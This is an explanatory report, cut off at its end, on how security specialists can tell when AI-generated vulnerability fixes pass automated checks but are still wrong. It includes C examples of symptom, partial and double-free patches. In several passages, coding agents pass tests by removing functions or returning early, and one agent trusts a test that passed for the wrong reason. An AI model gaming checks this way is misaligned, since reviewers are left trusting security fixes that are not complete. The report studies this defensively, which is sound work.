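# Security specialists' detection of incomplete or insecure AI vulnerability fixes

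## What a reviewer of an AI security fix has to decide

Automated program repair tools generate fixes for software. Early tools searched through possible edits or filled in templates. Most current tools use a large language model as an agent, which works in a loop of reading files, editing them, running commands and reacting to the output. Some of the faults these tools fix are security flaws, and in those cases a person often reads the proposed change at the end and accepts or rejects it.

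A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner did not intend. NIST, the US standards institute, uses much the same wording in its glossary entry *Software Vulnerability*. Suppose a program that opens pictures sets aside room for 100 numbers, and a doctored file makes it write a 101st. The extra number overwrites whatever the program stored next to that space, and an attacker who supplies the file may be able to choose that number. The *root cause* is the defect in the code that makes this possible. Here it might be a line that accepts the size stated at the top of the file without checking it, and that line could be hundreds of lines before the faulty write.

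A *proof of concept* is an input or short program that shows a vulnerability is real by triggering it. In this example, it is the doctored file. Other files would probably trigger the same vulnerability, and it might also be reachable through another feature of the program that relies on the same faulty line. Different inputs or routes to the same root cause are called *exploit variants*.

Memory errors often do damage without any obvious sign, so programmers look for them with a *sanitizer*, a tool that checks a program while it runs and reports illegal uses of memory. The best known is AddressSanitizer, part of the LLVM compiler project. LLVM's manual page, *AddressSanitizer*, gives an example in which a program creates an array on line 2, gives the memory back on line 3 and reads from it on line 4. The sanitizer stops the program at the read, and its report lists all three lines. Depending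 on what the programmer intended, the mistake could be giving the memory back too early on line 3 or reading it at all on line 4. According to LLVM, the tool raises no false alarms, so a report means a real fault. The absence of a report means only that this run on this input hit no error of the kinds the tool covers. A forgotten password check, for example, produces no report because it is not a memory error.

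A *patch*, or fix, is a change to the code that corrects a problem. Reviewers usually see a list of the lines it removes and adds. NIST's *patch management* (2016) says that patches are usually the most effective remedy for a software vulnerability and often the only complete one.

### From a crash to a proposed change

Many cases begin with a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs until one makes it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz has done this for open-source projects since 2016 and has found tens of thousands of bugs. The crashing input becomes the proof of concept, and the sanitizer supplies the report. The project's maintainers used to write the fix. In July 2026, Kilian and Ingram announced in *From Finding to Fixing* that OSS-Fuzz now passes the crash details and source code to CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, and attaches the agent's patch to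 eligible reports on C and C++ projects.

*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey of 64 repair tools by Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), divides a tool's work into analysing the vulnerability, generating a patch and validating it. The agent in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) alternates between the last two steps. Its prompt contains the sanitizer report, the source code of the twenty functions that an earlier stage ranked highest, and guidelines on what makes a good fix. The model can search and edit the code. After each edit, a verifier compiles the project with AddressSanitizer on, replays the original proof of concept and runs the project's existing tests. If anything fails, the model gets the failure output and tries again, for up to 150 turns. The run ends as soon as a patch passes every check.

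The seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA for systems that find and patch vulnerabilities with no human help, used much the same loop. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of the competition, every finalist rebuilt the program and replayed the proof of concept, and all but one also ran the project's tests. Only four had a separate component for finding the root cause.

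A *test-passing fix* is one that compiles, stops the known proof of concept and passes the existing tests, whether or not it is correct. Researchers mostly call this a "plausible patch". Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) use that term for their own system's output in *PATCHISLAND*, and acknowledge that in large programs automatic checks often cannot establish more than plausibility. The DARPA organisers evidently agreed, since they checked the submitted patches by hand after the competition.

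The agent has retried until the checks passed, so any remaining flaw in the fix is one those checks do not catch. A reviewer therefore learns almost nothing by rerunning them.

### Why a passing fix can still be wrong

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes the narrow question that each automatic check answers. Building the program shows whether the code still compiles. Replaying the proof of concept shows whether the known crashing input still crashes the program. Running the existing tests shows whether the behavior they cover still works.

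Their example comes from the programming language PHP, whose `range()` function builds a list of values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed PHP because a badly written condition could classify mixed inputs as text. PHP's developers corrected the condition. A more defensive fix leaves the condition alone, checks the types just before the dangerous step and throws an error if either input is not text. Both fixes stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests, but the defensive fix rejects calls that PHP deliberately allows, such as `range(9.9, '0')`, where one number is passed as text. The developers added a test with their fix that exposes this difference, but a reviewer looking at the first proposed fix for a flaw has no such test.

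The tool can write a new test itself. OpenAI's instructions for fixing a finding with its coding agent Codex call for one, along with the smallest safe change and a check that the issue no longer reproduces. But if the model that wrote the fix has misread the root cause, its test will probably reflect the same mistake.

A security fix is harder to judge than an ordinary bug fix because it must also make something impossible, for every input an attacker may choose. If an ordinary fix is meant to show a date in the right format, a test that shows the right date is decent evidence that it works. A few passing tests are weaker evidence for a security fix, because attackers look for the inputs that nobody tested. Hu and colleagues point out that vulnerability repair often has only a single exploit to work from, while ordinary repair often begins with a set of developers' tests.

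Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) turn the requirement into two conditions in *PatchBench*, a benchmark for AI patching agents. V is the vulnerable program, P is the patched program and R is a carefully checked correct version.

- **Security:** for any input that triggers the target error in V, running P on that input triggers no sanitizer error. P may refuse the input or handle it properly.
- **Behaviour:** for any input that R accepts, P triggers no sanitizer error and its observable output is equivalent to R's.

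Nobody can run every input covered by "for any input". Shen and colleagues approximate them with two ten-minute rounds of fuzzing per vulnerability, which yield a median of 33 new crashing inputs in one round and 4 in the other. Their manual review still found patches that passed with the root cause partly in place. *Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Models* (2021), an early study of language models as repair tools, notes that a pass guarantees the repair of the failing case but not of the vulnerability, because testing cannot prove that a bug is absent. There is also no R in real work, since nobody would need the AI's patch if a checked correct version existed.

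A *correct fix* removes the root cause, keeps the intended behaviour and adds no new flaw. Wheeler sets essentially the same standard in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. A wrong fix can stop only the visible failure (a *symptom fix*), block one attack route but leave another open (a *partial fix*), or close the reported vulnerability but create a new one (a *flaw-adding fix*).

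To judge whether a patch meets the standard, a reviewer has to work out much of what its writer should have known, including where the bad value comes from, who can influence it, and which other code uses it. Wheeler quotes a report in which the security company 1Password argues that, for complex vulnerabilities, this often takes at least as much understanding as writing a good patch from scratch. Some of that knowledge is not in the code. In its instructions, OpenAI tells users to supply the "expected invariant", the condition that must always hold, and directs Codex to ask before guessing what it is.

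### Scoring a reviewer

Two rates measure how well a reviewer separates wrong fixes from correct ones. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong fixes the reviewer rejects, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of correct fixes they reject.

Take twenty test-passing fixes, of which eight are wrong and twelve are correct, and give them to four imaginary reviewers.

| Reviewer | Wrong fixes rejected (of 8) | Correct fixes rejected (of 12) | Detection rate | False rejection rate |
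|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, careful | 6 | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| B, suspicious | 7 | 9 | 88% | 75% |
| C, rejects everything | 8 | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| D, tosses a coin (on average) | 4 | 6 | 50% | 50% |

C catches every wrong fix but shows no skill, because C rejects everything and could do so without opening a file. Anyone who rejects correct and wrong fixes at the same rate, as D does, also shows no skill, because their decisions don't depend on whether the fix is wrong. The gap between the two rates measures skill. It is 50 percentage points for A and about 13 for B, even though B catches more wrong fixes. An experiment that contains only wrong fixes can't measure this gap, so it can't show that A is more skilled than C.

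The gap weights both mistakes equally, but their consequences differ. Rejecting a correct fix leaves a known hole open until someone produces another fix, while accepting a wrong one leaves a hole that everyone believes is closed. Le and colleagues consider a fix strictly worse than no fix if it stops the proof of concept but breaks part of the feature, because it gives false assurance. A company with few patches and valuable secrets may reasonably prefer B.

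How many wrong fixes get through depends on the tool as well as the reviewer. A accepts eleven fixes, of which two, or about 18%, are wrong. If the tool had produced only two wrong fixes in twenty, and A's rates of accepting correct and wrong fixes had stayed the same, less than 4% of the accepted fixes would be wrong.

The rates also don't show why a reviewer rejected a fix. A reviewer who rejects a partial fix because of a poorly chosen variable name is counted as having detected the flaw, so it matters whether a study asked participants to point to the flaw or only to say yes or no.

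### Who the reviewers are

"People with security training" covers at least three groups. Students who have taken a short course know the names of common flaws and have practised on small programs. Developers with some security experience write software for a living and may have fixed a vulnerability or attended training, but security is not their main job. *Security specialists* are people whose work or substantial training is in finding, exploiting or fixing vulnerabilities. Students who miss a wrong fix are weak evidence about specialists, because they may lack the years of practice in following attacks through large programs that specialists may rely on. For the same reason, specialists' success is weak evidence that a course would give ordinary developers the same ability.

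The labels in a study also need checking. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) plan an experiment, piloted on eight PhD students, in which people repair vulnerabilities with and without an AI assistant. They will deliberately recruit freelance developers rather than security experts. Participants rate their Python experience and their security experience, each from 1 to 5. To analyze how helpful people find the AI, the researchers add the two ratings and split the group at the middle. A fluent Python programmer with no security background (5 + 1) therefore counts as more experienced than a middling one who has fixed several vulnerabilities (2 + 3). This is reasonable for a study of general developers, but it would be a mistake to treat the upper half as security specialists.

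Besides security skill, a reviewer needs to know how the software is supposed to behave. A specialist's knowledge of attacks would not help them recognize that `range(9.9, '0')` should work. A PHP maintainer would know this, but might miss an exploit variant that the specialist would try within minutes. A specialist who breaks into websites for a living may also be nearly a beginner with memory errors in C.

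Whether specialists notice wrong fixes is therefore two questions. The first is whether, given the same fixes and enough time, people who know more about attacks reject more of the wrong ones without also rejecting more of the correct ones. The second is whether they do so under the conditions in which fixes are actually reviewed, when the tests already pass, no one has warned the reviewer that this particular patch is bad, and more patches are waiting. Kilian and Ingram describe open-source maintainers overwhelmed with AI submissions, many of which take more effort to triage and review than they are worth. Under that load, a specialist may not have the afternoon it would take to find an attack route that a fix left open.

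## How machine fixes look right and are wrong

How much a reviewer has to find out depends on how the fix went wrong. A small C program that reads picture files can show the main ways a fix goes wrong. The files contain tables of records, and each table starts with two 32-bit numbers, `count` (the number of records) and `size` (the number of bytes in each record). The function `table_alloc` reserves memory for the records, and `table_fill` copies them in.

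```c
struct table { uint32_t count, size; unsigned char *data; };

int table_alloc(struct table *t, uint32_t count, uint32_t size) {
    uint32_t total = count * size;
    t->data = malloc(total);
    if (t->data == NULL) return -1;
    t->count = count;
    t->size = size;
    return 0;
}

int table_fill(struct table *t, const unsigned char *src, size_t len) {
    for (uint32_t i = 0; i < t->count; i++) {
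        if (len < t->size) return -1;
        memcpy(t->data + (size_t)i * t->size, src, t->size);
        src += t->size;
        len -= t->size;
    }
    return 0;
}
```

A picture has a palette table and a tile table, each with its own loading function. Assume that an earlier step rejects any file with a `size` of zero.

```c
int load_palette(const unsigned char *p, size_t len) {
    struct table t = {0};
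    if (len < 8) return -1;
    if (table_alloc(&t, read_u32(p), read_u32(p + 4)) != 0)
        return -1;
    int rc = table_fill(&t, p + 8, len - 8);
    if (rc == 0) rc = use_palette(&t);
    free(t.data);
    return rc;
}

int load_tiles(const unsigned char *p, size_t len) {
    struct table t = {0};
    int rc = -1;
    if (len < 8) return -1;
    if (table_alloc(&t, read_u32(p), read_u32(p + 4)) == 0 &&
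        table_fill(&t, p + 8, len - 8) == 0)
        rc = use_tiles(&t);
    free(t.data);
    return rc;
}
```

An unsigned 32-bit integer can't exceed 4,294,967,295. When a product is larger, C keeps only the remainder after dividing by 4,294,967,296. The proof of concept is a picture whose palette has a `count` of 268,435,457 and a `size` of 16. The true product is 4,294,967,312, but `total` becomes 16, so the program reserves only 16 bytes. The first record fills them, and the program writes the second past the end.

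AddressSanitizer stops the program at the `memcpy` line in `table_fill`. Its report also lists the `malloc` line in `table_alloc` that reserved the block. The root cause is the multiplication one line above the `malloc`, and the report doesn't list that line.

### Symptom fixes

An agent that starts from the crash may put its fix there:

```diff
 int table_fill(struct table *t, const unsigned char *src, size_t len) {
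+    if (t->count >= 268435457) return -1;   /* implausible count */
     for (uint32_t i = 0; i < t->count; i++) {
```

The program compiles, the proof of concept no longer crashes it, and the old tests still pass because they use small tables. But a `count` of 268,435,456, one less than the limit, makes the product 4,294,967,296, so `total` wraps to 0. A `count` of 134,217,729 with a `size` of 32 also passes the check, and the program then reserves 32 bytes for more than 134 million records. The fix also rejects a harmless table of 300 million one-byte records, which worked before.

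One clue is that the patch uses the same number as the proof of concept. If the agent had picked a round limit of 100 million, the check would look like a sensible precaution, but 100 million records of 43 bytes would still make `total` wrap. To find the problem in either version, the reviewer has to ask which values make `total` too small. That depends on `size`, which the new check doesn't test.

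In real programs the crash and the root cause can be much further apart. Shen and colleagues describe a fix for mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language. Its compiler turns a Ruby program into instructions that a virtual machine runs. When a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into an array. For one kind of assignment it used the wrong threshold and left 15 arguments unpacked, so the virtual machine treated an ordinary value as the address of an array and read memory it shouldn't have. mruby's developers corrected the threshold.

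An AI agent instead made the virtual machine check that the value was an array. That stopped the reported crash, but a similar assignment to part of an array still caused an illegal read. If the first argument was itself an array, the new check passed, and the program treated that array's contents as the whole argument list and computed a wrong answer without raising an error. A reviewer could discover this only by reading the compiler, but the crash report pointed to the virtual machine.

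Agents seem to use the crash report to decide where to make a fix. In an older benchmark, Shen and colleagues looked at 92 vulnerabilities that developers had fixed outside the crash stack, the chain of function calls in progress when the program failed. OpenAI's Codex, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, still edited a function on the crash stack in 64% of them. On the researchers' own benchmark, 41 of the same agent's 81 wrong fixes were local checks that other crashing inputs could bypass.

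### Partial fixes

This patch has the right check in the wrong place:

```diff
 int load_palette(const unsigned char *p, size_t len) {
     struct table t = {0};
     if (len < 8) return -1;
+    if (read_u32(p) > UINT32_MAX / read_u32(p + 4)) return -1;
     if (table_alloc(&t, read_u32(p), read_u32(p + 4)) != 0)
```

`UINT32_MAX` is the largest 32-bit number, so the new line rejects exactly those palettes whose product would wrap. A reviewer who checks the arithmetic will find it correct for every `count` and `size`. But the attacker can still put the same two numbers at the start of the tile table instead. The list of changed lines doesn't include `load_tiles`, so the reviewer has to search the program for every call to `table_alloc`. That takes seconds here, but it can take much longer in a large project, especially if some calls go through function pointers or someone has copied the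 faulty code elsewhere.

A fix can also be in the only possible place and still be partial because its check has a gap. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) traces an example in plexus-utils, a library that Java build tools use to unpack archives. If an archive contained a file named `../escape.txt`, the library wrote it outside the target folder. In 2016 the project's developers made the library refuse any file whose full path did not start with the path of the target folder. But the check compared the paths as plain text, so if the target was `/tmp/x/target`, a file in `/tmp/x/target_EVIL` also passed. The developers closed this gap more than nine years later by including the slash after the folder's name in the comparison.

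People wrote that 2016 fix, so partial fixes are not unique to machines. A survey of AI vulnerability research by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) cites an earlier study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability.

Iranmanesh and colleagues used two agents to find such gaps automatically. One writes an exploit for a known vulnerability, and the other patches the program until that exploit fails. The first agent then attacks the patched program, and the researchers' software runs each new exploit to confirm that it works. They tested this on 101 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent found a different working exploit after the patch had blocked the original one. The patches in the other 59% may also be incomplete, because the attacker had a limited budget. The researchers also gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude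 Code, one attempt at fixing each vulnerability. Its fixes blocked 78.1% of a hidden set of attacks that the projects' official fixes block.

### Flaw-adding fixes, and the correct one

This version puts the check where both loading functions will reach it:

```diff
     t->data = malloc(total);
     if (t->data == NULL) return -1;
+    if (total / size != count) {
+        free(t->data);
+        return -1;
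+    }
     t->count = count;
```

If the product of `count` and `size` overflowed, dividing it by `size` doesn't give `count`, so the check catches every overflowing pair. The fix also frees the memory before returning an error, which looks like proper cleanup. The proof of concept targets the palette, and `load_palette` returns immediately when `table_alloc` fails, so replaying the exploit causes no problem.

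However, `load_tiles` calls `free(t.data)` whether or not `table_alloc` succeeded. Before the patch, this was harmless because `t.data` was empty after a failure, and freeing an empty pointer does nothing. With the patch, `t.data` still holds the address of the block that `table_alloc` has just freed, so `load_tiles` frees it again. Freeing a block twice can corrupt the program's records of which memory is in use, and attackers can sometimes exploit that to take control. The patch therefore removes the old vulnerability but adds a new one that can be reached through the tiles.

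To notice the double free, a reviewer has to know which function is responsible for freeing the memory. C has no standard way to record this, so the reviewer has to read how each caller cleans up after an error. The sanitizer would report the double free at once if anyone tested an image with a malformed tile table, but the agent's checks include no such image.

New memory errors of this kind seem fairly rare. Shen and colleagues ran harmless inputs through programs that 11 agents had patched, and on average 95.7% of the patches produced no new sanitizer error. That test would miss the double free, though, because a harmless picture never reaches the new error path.

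The correct fix takes one line:

```diff
 int table_alloc(struct table *t, uint32_t count, uint32_t size) {
+    if (count > UINT32_MAX / size) return -1;
     uint32_t total = count * size;
```

It protects both loading functions and rejects a table before there is any memory to free. A reviewer might also see a version that calculates `total` with 64-bit numbers. On a 64-bit computer, this removes the overflow and allows tables larger than 4 gigabytes, but a tiny file can then make the program request that much memory. Choosing between the two fixes requires knowing how big a table the picture format allows, which the program's maintainers would know.

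All four patches add between one and four lines, and all four pass the same automatic checks.

### What experts found in the AI Cyber Challenge

*SoK*, the survey of the AI Cyber Challenge by Zhang, Park and colleagues, gives the most detailed count of such errors. The group includes people from three of the finalist teams and the organisers. They wanted to know which of the competition's 63 vulnerabilities (40 in C and 23 in Java) an ordinary coding agent could fix under good conditions, to tell whether a finalist had failed on a hard problem or an easy one. The organisers had written most of the vulnerabilities by hand and planted them in real open-source projects, so a model was unlikely to have seen the answers in its training data.

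The researchers tested Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a much simpler agent from the winning team's system that searches the code and writes a patch in a loop. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. For each vulnerability, each agent received the proof of concept, the sanitizer report and the crash stack, and had three runs with up to three patches per run. The researchers built each patched program, replayed the proof of concept and ran the project's tests. Two experts then cross-checked whether the passing patches were correct.

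The experts judged that 20 of Claude Code's 53 passing fixes (37.7%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (45.6%) were wrong. The models cost about $120 and $222 to run, respectively. Checking the fixes took the experts about one person-week per agent, or around 45 minutes per vulnerability assuming a 40-hour week.

The researchers worked under better conditions than most reviewers, because they had the organisers' data on the planted flaws and were deliberately looking for wrong fixes. The study also treats the experts' verdicts as correct, so it measures how often the agents were wrong but not how often experts miss a wrong fix.

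Zhang and colleagues sort the errors into five categories. The most familiar is the *wrong root cause*. In PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, certain files sent the program into an endless loop, and a common wrong fix was to limit the number of iterations. The program no longer hangs, but the condition that should have ended the loop is still wrong. To recognise this as a symptom fix, a reviewer has to work out why the loop never finished.

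A misleading sanitizer report led the agents to write an *incomplete fix* for the networking library Mongoose. The project keeps its code both as separate files and as one merged file, and markers in the merged file make the report list the separate files instead. The agents patched the files listed in the report and missed the merged copy. Nothing in the patch looks wrong, so a reviewer has to know that the merged copy exists to catch the mistake.

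*Changed behaviour* can occur in a secure fix, as it did with PHP's `range()`. One patch to the image library libavif stopped the crash but gave pixels at the edge of the picture the wrong colours. Converting those pixels correctly requires their neighbours' values, which the patch mishandled. The project's tests didn't cover this.

One of the *new bugs* came from a patch to systemd, the Linux system software, that removed a call to free memory and so caused a memory leak. This is the opposite mistake to the double free in the C example.

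The last category is *missing domain knowledge*. Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, keeps two lengths for a packet. The sender supplies one and can set it to anything, while the program has verified the other. Some patches relied on the sender's length. A reviewer who didn't know the difference would see a patch that checks a length before copying, as a good patch should.

The finalists' own systems, which ran in August 2025 on various commercial models, did better in some cases. The winner, Atlantis, submitted 37 patches that counted, and 31 were correct, an error rate of 16%. Buttercup, from the security company Trail of Bits, got 19 of 24 right, an error rate of 21%. The team Shellphish had no errors in 11 patches, perhaps because its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes and discarded doubtful patches. RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain each submitted about 60 patches,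 and 68% of RoboDuck's and 77% of FuzzingBrain's were wrong. Most of the wrong patches came in bursts on one or two challenges.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the more accurate systems all replayed several proofs of concept, fuzzed the patched program or had a model criticise the patch. The competition's 16 to 21% is not quite comparable with the 38 to 46% for the two coding agents, because the competition's figure counts every submitted patch that failed scoring. The organisers replayed all the teams' proofs of concept against each patch, so automatic tests may have caught some of the wrong patches without an expert.

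### Error rates of newer models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeats the experiment on the same 63 vulnerabilities with models available in February 2026: Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 Codex, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro. The team, which had built Atlantis, tested ten combinations of these models and four coding tools. Its members read all 630 patches by hand, and a second person checked 456.

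The best combinations fixed about 45 of the 63 vulnerabilities correctly, and the weakest about 36. Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet had fixed 33. About 20% of the best combinations' fixes that passed every automatic check were wrong, compared with about 40% for the weakest. The team ran each combination only once, so differences of a few patches don't mean much.

Team Atlanta also counted the kinds of error in 145 wrong patches, some of which had more than one:

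| Error | Entries |
|---|---|
| Changed or broken behaviour | 55 |
| Symptom fixed instead of root cause | 38 |
| Check too weak or missing | 28 |
| Wrong function or data type | 15 |
| Wrong protection strategy | 15 |
| Reviewers disagreed about the patch | 4 |

Changed behaviour is the largest group of errors, and knowledge of attacks helps least with it. In a typical example, a patch added a necessary null pointer check but then returned early from the function, skipping work that the program still needed to do. Kim and colleagues saw similar errors while building the patching part of Atlantis. Some of their agents quickly produced passing patches by removing a function or returning early, so the team ran more careful agents first.

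Knowing how attacks work helps more in spotting fixes that use the wrong protection strategy. One vulnerability imitated the flaw in Log4j2, a Java logging library that attackers could make fetch and run code from their own servers. Many agents limited fetching to a list of permitted protocols, but the correct fix was to turn it off.

Wrong fixes are easier to recognise next to a correct one. When Team Atlanta gave a model several passing patches for the same vulnerability and asked it to choose, its choices were at least as good overall as those of the best single agent. The team explains that the better patch tends to stand out because the others add redundant checks or touch unrelated code. A reviewer with only one proposed patch can't make that comparison.

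Two later studies tested newer models but checked the patches automatically. Le and colleagues used 112 past bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust projects and ran the tests the developers had added with their own fixes. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the proof of concept in 101 cases, but 33 of those patches failed the developers' tests. Claude Sonnet 4.0, an older model, failed them in 38 of 87 cases. It did worst in C and C++, where 23 of its 25 patches stopped the proof of concept but only 9 passed the developers' tests. These tests might reject a safe fix that behaves slightly differently from the developers' version.

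Shen and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on 213 vulnerabilities. To solve a task, a patch had to pass the project's unit tests and their two checks, one on new crashing inputs and one on the output from harmless inputs. Both models stopped more than 97% of the proofs of concept but solved only 57% to 59% of the tasks. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task barely helped.

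| Study | Agent and model | Passing fixes | How the researchers judged them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SoK* on the AI Cyber Challenge | Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53 passed all checks | Two experts | 38% |
| Team Atlanta | Ten combinations, early 2026 | Passed all checks | Manual review | About 20–40% |
| Le and colleagues | OpenCode, Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 stopped the proof of concept | Developers' tests | 33% |
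| Shen and colleagues | Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 207 stopped the proof of concept | New inputs, output and unit tests | 39% |
| Shen and colleagues | Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 208 stopped the proof of concept | New inputs, output and unit tests | 42% |

The bottom two rows probably overstate the problem a reviewer faces. Shen and colleagues chose vulnerabilities whose fix lies outside the crash stack, which makes them harder to fix than average. Some of the wrong patches also failed the unit tests, and an agent that ran those tests would have seen the failure and tried again.

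Their data allow a closer estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, which produced 126 patches that passed every test. Another 18 passed the unit tests and the new crashing inputs and failed only the comparison of outputs. The researchers read those 18 and found that all were wrong. Manual review also found that nine of the 126 (7.1%) left part of the root cause in place. So about 27 of the 144 patches (19%) were wrong, even though all 144 had passed more testing than most projects do.

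For models released up to the middle of 2026, a reviewer can expect between one in five and two in five test-passing fixes to be wrong, with the best models probably nearer one in five. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since, and the trends in Team Atlanta's results and in Le and colleagues' results suggest that the rate has fallen further.

Lbath and colleagues report a much lower number from practice. The rollback rate was 0.53% for fixes from OpenAI's Defense Factory, a patching pipeline for partners. People roll back a fix when they notice a problem, usually that the software has stopped working properly. Nobody has a reason to roll back a partial fix until an attacker finds the route it left open.

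## How specialists establish that a fix is wrong

A specialist can show that a fix is wrong by finding an input that still breaks the patched program. Anyone can rerun that input without trusting the specialist's judgement. There is no equivalent proof that a fix is correct. When a specialist finds nothing wrong, the value of their approval depends on what they tried.

Meta (2025) describes four steps in fixing a crash found by a fuzzer: analysing the crash report and the code, pinpointing the root cause, changing the code and verifying the change. A reviewer has to repeat all of these except the third, in the same order. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SeCuRepair*, trained a repair model to imitate security experts by classifying the flaw, tracing its root cause and planning a repair before editing anything. A reviewer who starts from the patch instead may check only whether the new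 line is correct in itself, as the overflow check in the palette loader is.

### Rebuilding the root cause

The raters in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* first got each vulnerable program running and replayed the proof of concept. They then worked out the root cause from the crash report and the program's behavior before judging the patches.

The crash report for the picture program gives two line numbers and also shows that the program wrote 16 bytes immediately after the end of a 16-byte block. The block should have been far larger, because the file specified 268,435,457 records of 16 bytes, which need more than 4 gigabytes. When the reviewer pauses the program at the `malloc` line in a debugger, `total` is 16 because the multiplication on the line above overflowed. The reviewer can now write down the rule that the program broke: the block must have room for `count` times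 `size` bytes, with the product calculated in full.

That rule is a guess until the reviewer tests its predictions. If the multiplication is the root cause, 268,435,455 records of 16 bytes should be harmless, because the product stays just under the limit. The program should request almost 4 gigabytes and stop when the file runs out of records. But 134,217,729 records of 32 bytes should make it write past a 32-byte block. If both predictions hold, the reviewer can use the rule to judge the patch. The symptom fix is wrong because `table_alloc` can still reserve a block that is too small, and the reviewer can establish this before finding an input that exploits it.

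The same method distinguishes two real patches for libsndfile, a library that reads audio files. Its decoder unpacks compressed sound in groups of 4 bytes per channel, and the code relied on every block holding a whole number of groups. A doctored file could specify a block length that broke this rule, causing the decoder to run past the end of its buffer. The agent developed in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* made the library reject such files when it read the header. OpenAI's Codex worked out the same rule, but after reading more code it instead added a check on each write inside the decoding loop. Both patches passed every automatic check, including 12 hours of fuzzing. A reviewer who has written the rule down can see that only the first patch enforces it.

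Some rules are much harder to recover. In another mruby flaw, the compiler lengthened an instruction from two bytes to three after it had already set the destination of a jump, so the jump landed in the middle of the instruction and the virtual machine misread what followed. Codex found this by writing its own program to print the compiled instructions. The specialised agent missed it and patched the place where the crash happened. A human reviewer would probably have to write a similar tool.

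### Following every route

The reviewer then lists every way an attacker can reach the root cause and checks that the fix covers all of them. In the picture program, a search for calls to `table_alloc` shows that the fix is incomplete. It is also worth searching for other code that multiplies two numbers from a file before reserving memory.

Checking whether a fix covers every affected function or route may catch more wrong fixes than any other step. In *SecProbe*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to repair vulnerabilities planted in 353 AI-generated programs and sorted 253 failed attempts by main cause. In 96 of them (38%), the agent had repaired only some of the affected functions or routes. The agents had to find the flaws as well as fix them, so the share may be lower when a crash report points to the flaw.

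Searching for similar text can miss bugs with the same cause. In the XML library libxml2, one function could leave the parser's reading position at the start of a one-byte string, and another function then moved it one step back, outside the string. Codex searched for the statement that moves the position back, found it once and concluded that the bug existed only there. It never opened the function that set up the bad state, although the crash report listed that function's file.

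Maintainers also miss vulnerable routes. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of access-control flaws, describes a missing permission check in the `forceDelete` function of the data platform InLong. The flaw remained for more than three years while the maintainers fixed closely related routes. Some AI patches for a different InLong flaw, disclosed in 2023, happened to fix this one too. A reviewer who compared those patches only with the official fix might have marked the extra protection as unnecessary.

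### Attacking the patched program

The reviewer can use the rule and the list of routes to build exploit variants, but usually has to do so from scratch. *PoCEvolve* (2026) reports that 70.2% of 26,803 published security patches included no test files.

Four files are enough to tell the picture program's patches apart:

| Input file | Symptom fix | Partial fix | Flaw-adding fix | Correct fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
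| Palette, 268,435,457 records of 16 bytes (the proof of concept) | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Palette, 134,217,729 records of 32 bytes | **Illegal write** | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Tile table, 268,435,457 records of 16 bytes | Rejects | **Illegal write** | **Double free** | Rejects |
| Valid palette, 300,000,000 records of 1 byte | **Rejects** | Loads | Loads | Loads |

The agent's checks cover only the first row, where all four patches behave alike. Only the numbers change in the second row, and only the route changes in the third.

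Each attack file has to crash the *unpatched* program before it can be used to test a patch. If the reviewer builds the tile file with only 20 bytes of data after the header, the program copies one 16-byte record, which fits, then finds too little data for a second and returns an error. Even the vulnerable version makes no illegal memory access, so the file would make any patch look effective.

Luo and colleagues found an AI agent relying on a test that passed for the wrong reason. One of their programs let users change a setting if the request carried the current version number of the settings and a nonce, a number that should work only once. The agent's patch left the nonce check broken. The agent tested the patch by sending the same request twice, and the program refused the second one, but only because the first had changed the version number. When the researchers reused the old nonce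 with the new version number, the program accepted the request and changed the setting from 22 to 99. A reviewer who reads "replay rejected" in the agent's test log therefore has to find out which check rejected the request.

Error paths need a separate check, because a patch usually adds at least one. For every new early exit, the reviewer asks what the function has reserved by then and what will release it. In the flaw-adding fix, the reviewer finds the double free this way, and the third row of the table confirms it.

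### Comparing behaviour before and after

Reviewers can use the old program as a standard wherever it worked properly. They run valid files through both versions and look for differences, but the files that come with a project rarely include the one that would reveal a difference, such as a picture with 300 million palette entries.

The patch is a better source of test files. Every new condition has a boundary, so the reviewer tries a value on each side. The symptom fix refuses any `count` of 268,435,457 or more, so the reviewer can test two palettes of one-byte records, one with 268,435,457 records and one with 268,435,456. The old program loads both, but the patched program loads only the smaller.

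Whether a patch that limits palettes to 256 colours is wrong is a matter of judgement. If the format's specification already sets that limit, the patch changes no valid picture, and the reviewer's only serious objection is the remaining overflow. If programs also use the format for scientific data, the patch breaks some existing files. No debugger or fuzzer can settle this, so a security specialist may need to ask a maintainer.

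### What automatic tools find

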